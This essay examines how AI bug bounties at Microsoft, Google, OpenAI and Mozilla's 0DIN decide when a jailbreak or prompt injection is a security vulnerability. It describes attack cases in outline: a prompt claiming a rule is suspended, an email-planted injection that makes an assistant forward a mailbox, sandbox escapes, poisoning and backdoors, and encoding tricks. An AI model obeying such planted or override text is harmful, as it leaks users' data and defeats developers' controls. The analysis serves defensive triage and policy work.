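# When a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability: the victim and trust-boundary test in AI bug bounties

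## What does the test ask?

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how people report flaws in AI systems, lists bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

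Every bounty has a scope, the published list of products and flaws that the company will consider. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* advises companies that pay for only some classes of report to specify which ones. When a report arrives, the company triages it, making a first decision on whether it is valid, how severe the flaw is and who should handle it. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, describes triage as checking whether the flaw poses a risk to the product and its end users. Triage takes staff time, and AI tools have made reports easy to write. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, reports that Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source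 bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid.

CISA's guide defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit. That definition works for a database that leaks passwords, but it is too broad for a chatbot. People keep finding ways to make a model produce text that its maker tried to prevent, and nearly all of them would count as vulnerabilities. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI therefore each apply some version of a narrower test, under which a finding is a security vulnerability if an attacker can use it to harm someone other than the person typing or to cross a permission boundary.

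### How a stranger's text reaches a model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past the restrictions on its output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies it as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's own user. Some techniques in NIST's catalogue need no technical skill, such as asking the model to play a character without rules or forbidding it to refuse. Others encode the request, for example in base64, which the model can read but which its safety training may not have covered. The prompter is the person who knowingly types or submits the instructions. A self-jailbreak is a jailbreak whose effects stay in the prompter's own session.

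Early chatbots worked mostly from one person's messages and the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains that a conversation may now include content from many sources, including the internet. For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to their email to summarize the unread messages. Software around the model fetches those messages and adds them to the model's context, the text the model works from, which also contains the system prompt and the user's request. The model's output may then include a command to a tool, such as one to send an email. The software executes the command, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. An assistant that works in this loop is called an agent.

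NIST traces many security flaws in these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data, and the database runs them. Vendors try to solve the problem by training models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists system messages, developers, users and online text as sources that a model has to rank by trust. But this ranking is learned, and models sometimes fail to follow it.

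Prompt injection is adversarial text that exploits this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the person prompting the model enters the text. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in a web page, document or email that someone else's assistant reads during ordinary work. NIST points out that in many indirect attacks the person harmed is the model's own user.

### The two conditions

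A finding needs to meet only one of the test's two conditions:

- **Victim condition:** an attacker can harm someone other than the prompter.
- **Boundary condition:** an attacker gains data, actions or functions that their permissions do not allow.

The victim condition requires only that someone can be harmed. CISA's guide tells companies to limit researchers to the minimum exploitation needed to confirm a flaw, so a good report shows how the flaw could harm someone without harming anyone.

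The boundary condition rests on the older idea of a trust boundary, a line between parties or components with different permissions that the system must enforce. Examples include the line between two customers' accounts and the line between a program and the operating system it runs on. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* compares the term with Microsoft's "security boundary", which the security engineer Crispin Cowan describes as, in practice, a trust boundary that Microsoft has defended robustly for a long time. In the post's example, Microsoft stopped treating User Account Control, the Windows feature that keeps programs from running with administrator rights by default, as a boundary before it shipped, because an internal team had shown that nobody could defend it. The post's author dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending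 it. The same concern applies to AI products, because a vendor that chooses which lines count as boundaries also chooses much of what the boundary condition covers.

A model's refusals do not count as a trust boundary, even though a successful jailbreak gets the prompter something the vendor meant to withhold. NIST lists three attackers' goals that are familiar from older security work: disrupting a service, corrupting its results, and getting at private information. For generative AI it adds a fourth, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the limits on what the system will produce. A self-jailbreak typically serves only this fourth goal, because the prompter gets forbidden text but no access to an account, file or tool that was previously closed to them. Vendors commonly label such output a content issue and handle it outside the security process.

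Google's reward criteria for AI bugs (2023) included an early version of the idea. They excluded jailbreaks and other bad content generated "in your own session". They accepted prompt injections that are invisible to victims and change the state of a victim's account. They also accepted the theft of a confidential model's exact weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which need not hurt any user. The criteria therefore contained both conditions, though Google did not name them. OpenAI (2026) drew a similar line when it launched a separate bounty for safety problems. Text that hijacks "a victim's agent" is in scope, general jailbreaks are out of scope, and access beyond a user's authorized permissions goes to the security bounty.

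A triager can apply the test by asking four questions in order.

1. **Who wrote the instructions?** Either the prompter did, or someone else whose text the model picked up along the way.
2. **Whose session ran them?** The session determines which accounts, files and tools the model could reach.
3. **Whose data or account changed?** A leak counts as a change here, even if every file stays where it was.
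4. **What permission did the attacker exceed?** The comparison is with what the attacker could already do without the flaw.

The first two answers identify who is attacking and who is exposed, but they don't settle whether the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. For example, NIST describes direct attacks in which a user steers an agent into running the user's own database queries against the system behind it. Such an attack can still meet the boundary condition, even though the user wrote the instructions and ran them in their own session.

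### The same instruction, typed and planted

Suppose Maria has a personal email account and an assistant that can read and send mail from it. The system prompt forbids the assistant from forwarding mail in bulk to outside addresses. Maria types a message telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an address she gives, and adds that the rule is suspended for a test. The assistant forwards everything.

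Maria wrote the instruction, her session ran it, and the mail was hers. She could have forwarded it by hand. Neither condition holds, so this is a self-jailbreak, and a bounty that applies the test will not pay for it. The vendor may still want to know that its rule failed. The verdict depends on the account being Maria's own. If it belonged to an employer that had blocked outside forwarding, the assistant would have let her do something her permissions did not allow, and the answer to the fourth question would change.

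Now an attacker puts the same instruction at the bottom of an email to Maria. When she asks the assistant to summarize her unread mail, it reads the message and forwards her whole mailbox to the attacker. Both conditions hold because the attacker's instruction ran in Maria's session and leaked mail that the attacker had no right to read.

The model failed in the same way both times. A sentence in its context overrode a developer's rule that should have outranked it, and the model issued the same command to the same tool. The second failure is arguably worse, because text in a stranger's email should rank below both Maria's requests and the developer's rule, and that is a reason to train models against it. But the test's verdict depends on who could exploit the failure and whom that would harm. A researcher who demonstrates the attack between two of their own test accounts has harmed nobody,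 but the report still meets the victim condition because a stranger could do the same to Maria.

In its advice on designing agents, OpenAI says an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Maria's assistant has a sink in both cases because it can send mail, but someone other than Maria controls a source only in the planted case.

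Vendors worry about attacks similar to the planted case. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's web browser with a built-in agent, describes a hypothetical email that makes the agent forward tax documents to an attacker. It also reports an exploit found by OpenAI's automated attacker, which planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's list of qualifying bugs includes an injection that summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account.

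### Why there are two conditions

The victim condition is enough for cases like Maria's, but not for every case. Many assistants can also write and run code in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the code away from the machine underneath. Running strange code there doesn't let the prompter do anything new. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, quotes OpenAI's rules of the time, which described code execution in the sandbox as an intended product feature and put it out of scope.

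Suppose instead that the prompter's code exploits a flaw in the sandbox and starts running on the vendor's host machine. The prompter wrote the instructions and ran them in their own session, and no other user's data has changed. Those three answers are the same as in Maria's first case. The fourth differs because no customer has permission to run code on the host.

| Question | Maria types the instruction | An email carries the instruction | Code escapes the sandbox |
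|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the instructions? | Maria | An attacker | The prompter |
| Whose session ran them? | Maria's | Maria's | The prompter's |
| Whose data or account changed? | Maria's | Maria's | No other user's |
| What permission did the attacker exceed? | None | Access to Maria's mail | Access to the vendor's host |
| Which condition holds? | Neither | Both | Boundary condition |

If the test had only the victim condition, the triager would have to reject the sandbox report or argue about whether a vendor counts as a victim when an outsider reaches its server but touches nothing. Under the boundary condition, the access is enough. OpenAI's 2024 rule required reporters to prove where their code ran, but not to identify a victim. Anyone who claimed an escape had to submit the output of a command that prints the system's details, and a kernel (the core of the operating system)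 dated 2016 meant that the code was still inside the sandbox.

An attack can also have a victim without crossing a trust boundary. In another of OpenAI's examples, someone hides text in their own apartment listing so that an assistant will recommend it whatever the user asked for. The attacker is allowed to write the listing and reaches no private data or tools, but the person looking for a home is still worse off. Not every vendor would call that a security flaw. In its severity table for AI systems, Microsoft classifies an attack that only manipulates the output as a content issue, and reserves its higher ratings for prompt injections that expose another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf.

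## Why should it matter who is harmed?

The test closely follows questions that software companies already asked about ordinary bug reports. Raymond Chen (2023), in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, describes a report to Microsoft, where Chen works on Windows. It said that editing a settings file in a user's own folder could make a program run any command. For such reports, Chen usually asks who the attacker is, who the victim is, and what the attacker has gained. Only the user or an administrator can edit that file. If the user edits it, the attacker and victim are the same person. An administrator already has power over every user's files.

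Microsoft's *Dubious security vulnerability* (2025), a later post on the same blog, describes a program that crashes when someone drags an icon into a corner and presses Alt+F4 while still holding the mouse button. The crash looks like a real bug, but it only stops the person who causes it from working, and that person could have just closed the window. In both cases the attacker is the person at the keyboard. With an AI assistant, the attacker can be someone else, as Maria's planted email showed.

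The closest older parallel to the self-jailbreak is self-XSS. In cross-site scripting, or XSS, an attacker gets code to run in someone else's browser as though a trusted website had sent it. The code may steal the session token that keeps the person logged in. In self-XSS, the victim has to enter the malicious code themselves. In its severity table for online services, Microsoft rates XSS as Critical if it can compromise session tokens without any action by the victim, and as Low if the victim must input the code. According to a reply in Mozilla's bug tracker, Mozilla's bounty excludes self-XSS altogether.

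### What Windows counts as a boundary

To say what an attacker has gained, a company needs a record of what the attacker had no right to do. Microsoft publishes such a record for Windows in its servicing criteria, which list ten security boundaries. Each boundary is a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The user boundary, for example, separates one user's code and data from another's. If a reported flaw violates the purpose of a boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, it normally considers addressing the flaw in a later version of Windows.

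Microsoft counts something as a boundary only if it has named it as one. The line between an administrator and the kernel does not count, because administrators can already disable security features and uninstall updates. Reporters keep missing this, and in another post titled *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Raymond Chen (2026) responds to one who had turned off two security features by editing the registry, where Windows stores settings. Those edits require administrator privileges, so Chen compares the report to calling a door lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

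Microsoft also has a class of "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but have known limits. One of them loads programs at memory addresses that an attacker can't easily predict. By default, Microsoft does not issue updates for bypasses of these features. It reasons that the attacker would still need to find a flaw in a security boundary or trick the user. Yet it pays bounties for bypasses of many of these features.

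A model's refusals fit this class fairly well, since they make misuse harder and people keep getting past them. But Microsoft's reason for not fixing bypasses only partly applies to them. An attacker who works out a program's memory addresses must still get past a boundary to do damage, whereas someone who gets a model to write a synthesis route for a nerve agent already has the text they wanted, with no further boundary in the product to get past.

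### The confused deputy

What people type into their own session can harm someone else, though self-XSS might suggest otherwise. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold shared use of its computers. Users could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output to it. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

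The user made the request in their own session and still destroyed data they had no permission to touch. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. Hardy's remedy is to give the program a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would then write debugging output using only a token supplied by the user, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply a token for it.

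Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. New permissions can likewise make a jailbreak more harmful. Suppose a company connects its chatbot to a customer database through an account that can edit every record. A prompt that used to produce only rude text might now change another customer's address, even though the model is the same.

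Maria's assistant was also a deputy when it followed the planted email, because it used Maria's authority to act on a stranger's words. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). The post argues that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy but may never fully fix a model, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. It therefore recommends limiting what the surrounding software lets the model do. One rule it cites is that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should be reduced to that person's. Under this rule, Maria's assistant could not have forwarded her mailbox while reading a stranger's email, however persuasive the email was.

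### The argument for the test, and what it assumes

Security protects people and organizations from adversaries. A flaw helps an adversary only if it gives them power over something they could not already control. Someone who jailbreaks a model in their own session gets no new power over anyone else's data, and a person gains nothing by using a model to do what they could already do. On this argument, the product misbehaves, but there is no attacker for the vendor to keep out.

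This argument is persuasive for accounts and files, where the operating system limits what users can do to what they are permitted to do. A chatbot can give users new abilities without giving them new permissions. A novice who gets a model to write working ransomware gains no permission inside the product, but may now be able to do something they could not do before. The argument is therefore much weaker for abilities than for permissions, and this weakness matters most when the people at risk do not use the product.

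Even for permissions, the argument assumes that somebody knows what the prompter's permissions are. This is easy in the example from Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, where a weakness that lets an administrator change the permissions on any file is not a vulnerability, but the same weakness is one if it lets an ordinary user do so. Windows records who is an administrator, but an assistant's developer may not have recorded who is allowed to read the text the model works from. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, describes applications that give a model database rows or a PDF to summarize in general terms. Users can sometimes get the original text simply by asking for it. Whether they had permission to read it depends on what the developer intended, and a triager's only evidence of that may be a sentence in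 the system prompt.

The argument also assumes that the prompter consents. The Hacker News' *Facebook Self-XSS Scam Fools Users into Hacking Themselves* (2014) describes a message that promised a way to hack any Facebook account. Readers had to open the target's profile, open the browser's developer console and paste in code, which attacked their own account. They knew they were pasting code, and some presumably meant harm, but none had agreed to what it did.

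Older practice is strict about attacks that rely on tricking the user. In a post about a script that deletes files, Raymond Chen (2023) argues that anyone who tricks a user into running a suspicious script has in effect tricked them into granting full access to their account. The attack exploits no flaw in Windows. This strictness is reasonable, because otherwise every product that runs commands would count as vulnerable if its users could be persuaded to run harmful ones. But it seems less fair to chatbot users. Few people have reason to open a developer console, whereas chatbot users ordinarily copy prompts that others recommend, and an encoded prompt can hide its purpose from the person pasting it.

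Finally, the argument holds only if refusals do not enforce permissions. David C's account of how models work is a good reason not to use refusals this way, but some developers do. Suppose a support chatbot has a customer's whole file in its context and an instruction to tell callers only the delivery date. The model's refusal is then the only access control, so a jailbreak that gets the rest of the file meets the boundary condition. The developer should not have put the file there, but the caller has still obtained data they had no right to see.

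What a vendor tells its customers also matters. Microsoft's severity table for Windows includes "security assurances", which are features that customers expect to protect them because Microsoft has said or implied that they will. Similarly, a vendor that advertised its model's refusals as protection for confidential data would find it hard to call a failure to refuse a content issue.

### Direct and indirect attacks

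NIST's distinction between direct and indirect attacks resembles the victim and trust-boundary test, but it does not depend on who is harmed. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the access the attacker needs. A direct attack requires only "query access", the ability to send prompts to the system, while an indirect one requires "resource control", the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read.

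Most indirect attacks meet the victim condition, because the attacker and the user are different people. The harm can be small, though. NIST's examples include planted text that makes the model perform a slow task before answering or forbids it to use its search tool. Direct attacks are harder to sort because some meet the boundary condition, so a vendor that rejected them all would reject some real vulnerabilities.

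Under NIST's category of misuse enablement, a jailbreak is an attack even when the prompter is the only person involved, because the prompter gets around restrictions set by the system's owner. But the taxonomy doesn't recommend how much risk an organization should tolerate, so it doesn't settle which reports a bounty should accept. A company can agree that a jailbreak is an attack on its rules and still send the report to a team outside security.

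### A bounty that pays for jailbreaks

Mozilla's 0DIN programme uses the word "boundary" much more broadly. Launched in June 2024, it pays for flaws in other companies' AI products, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* defines security boundaries as rules or assumptions about what an AI system should never do. Reporters should be able to say that the model failed to refuse or prevent something it should have. Under this definition, a self-jailbreak can cross a security boundary without affecting anyone else.

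0DIN's *Program Scope* listed five categories for models in mid-2026, and 0DIN had three more for applications and agents.

| Target | Category | What the reporter achieves | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompt extraction | Reveals the system prompt | $100 |
| Model | Guardrail jailbreak | Gets restricted content | $500–$1,000 |
| Model | Interpreter jailbreak | Escapes the sandbox for code or tools | $2,500 |
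| Model | Content manipulation | Puts harmful or misleading material into what the model reads or writes | $5,000 |
| Model | Weights and layers disclosure | Obtains the model's parameters and architecture | $15,000 |
| Application | Read violation | Extracts data without authorization | $1,000–$5,000 |
| Application | Write violation | Changes data without authorization | $2,500–$7,500 |
| Application | Execute violation | Runs commands or code without authorization | $5,000–$15,000 |

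The $100 for prompt extraction is nominal, because 0DIN marked that category as not applicable for every model on the list. Jailbreaks may earn more than the table suggests, because under its October 2026 terms 0DIN rates them from low to high severity and pays up to $5,000 for a high rating.

Sandbox escapes and weight theft would also meet the boundary condition, and content manipulation often has a victim. The disagreement with the test is mostly about guardrail jailbreaks, which are near the bottom of 0DIN's own price list.

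0DIN still has to limit which jailbreaks it buys. It uses standard tests, such as whether the output contains enough of a nerve-agent synthesis, or reproduces at least 80% of a passage from the first Harry Potter book. Since March 2026, according to Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, a jailbreak must work in at least two content categories. 0DIN scores it as follows:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × retargetability + 0.30 × fidelity)

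The formula scores a jailbreak on four factors, none of which depends on who is harmed. They are the share of vendors affected, the share of models affected, retargetability (how well the jailbreak adapts to different kinds of content), and fidelity (how useful the output is). A jailbreak that worked on half the vendors and half the models, with full marks for the other two factors, would score 8 out of 10.

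For agents, 0DIN replaces this formula with four criteria, which Eddings lists: whether the attack reads, writes or executes something, how serious the impact is, how the attack reaches the victim, and how many products it affects. Every qualifying report must involve private data. Attacks that need no action from the victim rate highest for delivery, and 0DIN won't pay for one that requires the victim to paste a prompt into their agent, which is essentially the self-XSS exclusion again. So 0DIN applies something close to the victim condition once a model can act, and departs from it mainly when the result is text.

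0DIN can use the broader definition partly because it doesn't have to repair the models. According to 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, validated submissions become test probes, findings for customers or signals for evaluating models, so a jailbreak is useful to 0DIN even if nobody knows how to fix it. 0DIN's disclosure terms also treat model flaws differently from application flaws. A vendor that responds gets up to 120 days to fix an application flaw before 0DIN publishes it. Model flaws have no such deadline, and 0DIN waits to publish them until it judges that they no longer materially affect mainstream models.

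The narrower test lets a triager reject a self-jailbreak without deciding how bad the output was, and it keeps the security team focused on flaws that put someone at risk. But a vendor that discards the report may miss an early warning of an attack. NIST lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, so wording that defeats a model's rules in the prompter's own session might also work from a planted email.

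0DIN's definition would catch that weakness earlier, and the two-category rule helps select for it. Eddings argues that a jailbreak limited to one kind of content probably exploits a quirk of tuning, while one that works across several kinds suggests a structural weakness. But the definition requires 0DIN to judge content, and its choices can look arbitrary. For example, it refused jailbreaks about illicit substances for the Claude models on its mid-2026 list but stated no such exclusion for Gemini. Its vocabulary is also less informative for customers, since a broken "security boundary" might mean that a model leaked a password or that it recited a chapter of a children's novel.

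A company can pay for a finding without calling it a boundary violation, as Microsoft does with many of its defense-in-depth features. OpenAI takes the same approach to some AI risks through its separate safety bounty.

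## What do the rules of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI say?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all exclude self-jailbreaks from their public bounties. They differ on which harms to another person count as security issues, and on how to treat a finding that harms only the company. None of them states the test as two conditions. Each has spread its rules over several documents and changed them since 2023, so the date of a rule matters.

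### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft works from two documents. Its severity classification, which it also calls a "bug bar", lists types of flaw in AI systems and rates them from Critical down to Low. Its bounty rules cover Copilot, its AI assistant. Since February 2025, a Copilot finding has needed a rating of at least Moderate to earn money. Before that, it had to be rated Important or Critical.

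Microsoft announced its AI severity classification in August 2023 in the post *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The post used the term "command injection" for instructions, including specially crafted images, that make a model deviate from its intended behaviour. Adding irrelevant text to a prompt did not count, but an instruction that made the model perform a completely different task did. Microsoft left the flaw out of scope if only the attacker saw the manipulated response, and rated its severity higher if other users saw the response directly or if the product used it to make decisions that affected them.

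This was a broad version of the victim condition, because the attacker only had to put a manipulated answer in front of somebody else. Microsoft has since narrowed it. In the June 2026 version of the classification, Microsoft treats prompt injection as follows:

| What the injection lets an attacker do | Action needed from the victim | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | None | Critical |
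| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | One or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | Makes no difference | No rating, because this is a content issue |

Both rated outcomes in this table involve another user, and data or actions that the attacker had no permission for. A prompt injection therefore has to meet both of the test's conditions to get a severity rating, although the test itself requires only one. A self-jailbreak can't get a rating because it involves no other user.

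The line between Critical and Important is unclear in Maria's case. Her assistant reads the planted email because she asks it to summarize her unread mail. She doesn't click on anything the attacker sent, which suggests Critical, but the attack depends on her request. Microsoft gives "zero click" and "one or more clicks" as its examples and does not say whether ordinary use of the assistant counts as interaction.

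### Two ways to show someone a false answer

In late 2024, the same classification contained a contradiction. Microsoft already treated an injection that only altered the output as a content issue. But it rated poisoning, which means tampering with a model during training or with its training data, as Critical if other users saw the result and Low if only the attacker did.

Suppose a travel assistant sends a customer to a fraudulent booking site. If the attacker planted text in a hotel review that the assistant read while answering, the late-2024 table classed this as a content issue. If the attacker put false reviews into the model's training data, the table rated it Critical, even though the customer reads the same recommendation and loses the same money.

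There is a decent argument for treating poisoning as more severe than planted text, because a poisoned model can mislead every customer until the company retrains or replaces it, whereas planted text affects only the sessions in which the model reads it. Microsoft also required proof that the poisoning affected the final model, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) that survived training. But the rating depended on who saw the output, and a planted review on a popular site could also reach many people.

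The Low rating is also hard to defend. Someone who tampers with Microsoft's training code has probably entered a system closed to them, even if nobody else sees the output. A rating based only on who sees the output leaves out that intrusion, which the boundary condition would cover.

Microsoft has since removed the poisoning rows. According to the revision history of its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft dropped "model manipulation", the category that contained poisoning, from its bounty awards on September 16, 2025. The only reason given is to match the severity classification. Deleting the rows that treated a manipulated answer as a serious harm ended the contradiction inside the table. A report about poisoning could still succeed, since Microsoft reserves the right to classify unlisted flaws as it sees fit. The 2023 post also put direct changes to a model's stored weights under tampering,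 a category Microsoft already used for ordinary software.

The bounty rules changed in the same direction. In its rules of late 2024, Microsoft excluded injections that influenced only decisions about the attacker, or that "generate content that is shown only to the attacker". Read alone, that wording did not exclude an injection that showed false content to someone else. The current Copilot rules, last revised in April 2026, exclude injections that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". The word "security" rules out most injections of that kind. A customer cheated by a planted review is a victim in the ordinary sense, but the harm is neither a leak nor a privileged action, the only impacts that get an injection a rating.

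Microsoft used the same wording in a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work and school accounts. The bounty ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026 for participants in a live hacking event. It also excluded flaws in agents that a user had designed or built insecurely.

### Where Microsoft keeps the boundary condition

Microsoft defines prompt injection in terms of harm to other users, and it covers most findings that don't affect another user under the categories it already used for online services. Its award table includes code injection, improper access control and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests that the attacker could not send directly. A sandbox escape could fall under one of these categories even if it harms no other user.

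If someone escapes the sandbox using a cleverly worded prompt, a triager who reads Microsoft's exclusion literally could reject the report as a prompt injection that affects no other users. The outcome might depend on whether the triager classifies the report by the prompt or by the flaw in the sandbox. Microsoft would presumably choose the flaw, since it is unlikely to ignore a stranger running code on its servers, but the rules leave this unclear.

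Microsoft has also changed its position on system prompts. In 2023, it listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability and based the severity on how confidential the prompt was. By June 2026, it had stated that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability, whether the attacker does it by talking to the service or by other means. In terms of the four triage questions, Microsoft has decided that a prompter who reads the system prompt exceeds no permission. Extracting another user's input still counts as a vulnerability, and Microsoft rates it Important if the input is confidential.

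Microsoft assesses content issues separately and lists eleven categories, ranging from information about chemical and nuclear weapons to profanity. It decides whether each report is in scope for investigation but gives it no severity rating. It considers how deep the response goes, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. One category, "malicious uses", covers output that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed for harmful activity. The novice who gets working ransomware from a chatbot would fit there, so Microsoft wants such cases reported even though it does not call them vulnerabilities.

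In 2023, Microsoft told researchers to send findings that affected only the attacker to the product's own feedback channel. Researchers can now submit content reports through the same portal as vulnerabilities, under the label "AI derived harm", but these typically earn no bounty. Microsoft's security team cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material, however, and directs people to other channels. Microsoft also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. If a researcher finds a general jailbreak in Copilot and follows that advice, OpenAI's public bounties exclude it too.

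### Google's criteria of 2023

Google published its first AI criteria in October 2023 as a table of attack scenarios, each marked in or out of scope. Google accepted hidden prompt injections that change the state of a victim's account, and injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. For example, an attack on a tool that decides whether to suspend someone's account might qualify even if the attacker never touched the account.

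The phrase about changing an account's state left a gap, because an injection that copies all of Maria's mail to a stranger but alters nothing doesn't obviously change the state of her account. Neither of the two prompt injection scenarios mentioned leaks. Google would very likely have accepted a report of this theft under a general row, which admitted anything that clearly met its usual standards for a security or abuse issue, but a researcher would have had to infer that from the table.

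Google was more consistent than Microsoft about poisoning. It accepted backdoors and manipulated training data only when someone used the model's output to change a victim's account or data. A poisoned model that only recommended a fraudulent hotel site would not have qualified, nor would a planted review with the same effect, at least under the rows written for those attacks.

Google's criteria also excluded reports of people using an AI product to do something harmful that other tools already made possible, such as getting a dangerous answer that was already online. This exclusion applied whether or not there was a victim. Raymond Chen similarly asks of ordinary bug reports what the attacker has gained. Google's test was whether the product let the attacker do something they couldn't do without it, while the boundary condition is whether they did something they weren't permitted to do.

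### Abuse risks and vulnerabilities

Google placed these AI criteria in its reward programme for abuse risks. As of March 2025, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defined an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage to a user or platform when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Unlike a security vulnerability, which has a loophole that needs fixing, an abuse risk is often part of the feature itself, so Google may keep the feature and add protections against exploiting it at scale.

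One of Google's examples is changing a business's rating on Google Maps by submitting large numbers of fake reviews that Google's defences fail to detect. Anyone may write a review, so the attacker crosses no permission boundary, but people who rely on the rating are worse off. In another example, a social network lets users upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. Each lookup is allowed, but without a limit on the number of lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a large database of users.

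These attacks have victims but cross no clear trust boundary, like the apartment listing that misled an assistant's user. Google can accept them without claiming that the attacker broke into anything, but the report must describe a technique. A report of one business with suspicious reviews will not qualify, because it identifies a case of abuse without showing how Google's defences failed.

Prompt injection resembles abuse risks in some ways. An assistant is supposed to read email, and if David C is right that models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, there may be no single flaw to fix. On that view, it made sense for Google to put its AI criteria in an abuse programme. Stealing a model's weights fits the idea of abuse less well, and Google said the AI scope covered traditional security vulnerabilities as well as risks specific to AI.

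Google's abuse programme also used different criteria from Microsoft's table, combining impact with probability. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of users at risk. Financial loss from a misleading answer could count towards impact if the report was in scope. Probability covered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim was to notice. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation, but the only such factor in its injection table is whether the attack needs user interaction.

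### Did Google exclude prompt injection in 2025?

Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google put the rewards for abuse and security issues in one table, and a single panel now reviews both and pays the highest reward under either. Reporters therefore have less reason to worry about whether a finding counts as abuse or security. Google accepts findings based on their result, and most results match at least one of the test's two conditions.

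| Result that Google accepts | Condition that explains it |
|---|---|
| Changes to a victim's account or data | Both |
| A leak of sensitive information without the user's approval | Both, if the information belongs to someone else |
| Persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment | Victim condition, and often both |
| Convincing phishing through HTML that persists and reaches other users on a Google-branded site | Victim condition |
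| Extraction of a model's parameters | Boundary condition |
| Use of server-side features without authorization | Boundary condition |
| Persistent denial of service | Victim condition, if other people lose the service |

The leak in the second row fills the gap in the 2023 criteria. The phishing row is unusual because the attack may only show another person a deceptive page. Google accepts it only if the page carries no warning about user-generated content and the attack is convincing. Visitors have some reason to trust a page that looks like Google's own, so the deception uses Google's name. A false sentence in a chatbot's answer might also exploit that trust, but Google directs reports of content issues elsewhere.

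Some prompt injections must be in scope for Google's program, although SecurityWeek also reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. According to *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, a news report on the same launch, Google's own examples of qualifying bugs include two that are prompt injections by any usual definition: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and the injection that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker.

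Google's reason for the exclusion helps to reconcile the two accounts. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a bounty is not the right format for "content-related issues", so the exclusion most likely covers only injections whose sole result is bad content. An injection that unlocks a door changes something that belongs to a victim, and the programme accepts that result whatever the method. A researcher who relied on the press summary might not have reported a serious attack.

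Google asks people to report the excluded issues through the tools inside its products and to include the model, the context and other metadata. Like Microsoft, Google wants these reports, but it doesn't pay for them.

### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks for a different reason. In 2023 it wrote on its bounty page, which TechTarget quoted, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". They often require substantial research, so OpenAI wanted them reported on a separate form, where its researchers could use them to improve the model. It made an exception when a model's response had an additional security impact that someone could directly verify on a service covered by the bounty.

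OpenAI's argument is based on how hard a problem is to fix, regardless of who is harmed. Applied strictly, it would exclude many attacks, including indirect prompt injection, which is hard to fix with one discrete change even when it empties a stranger's mailbox. Such attacks could still qualify for the bounty because of the exception for verifiable security impact.

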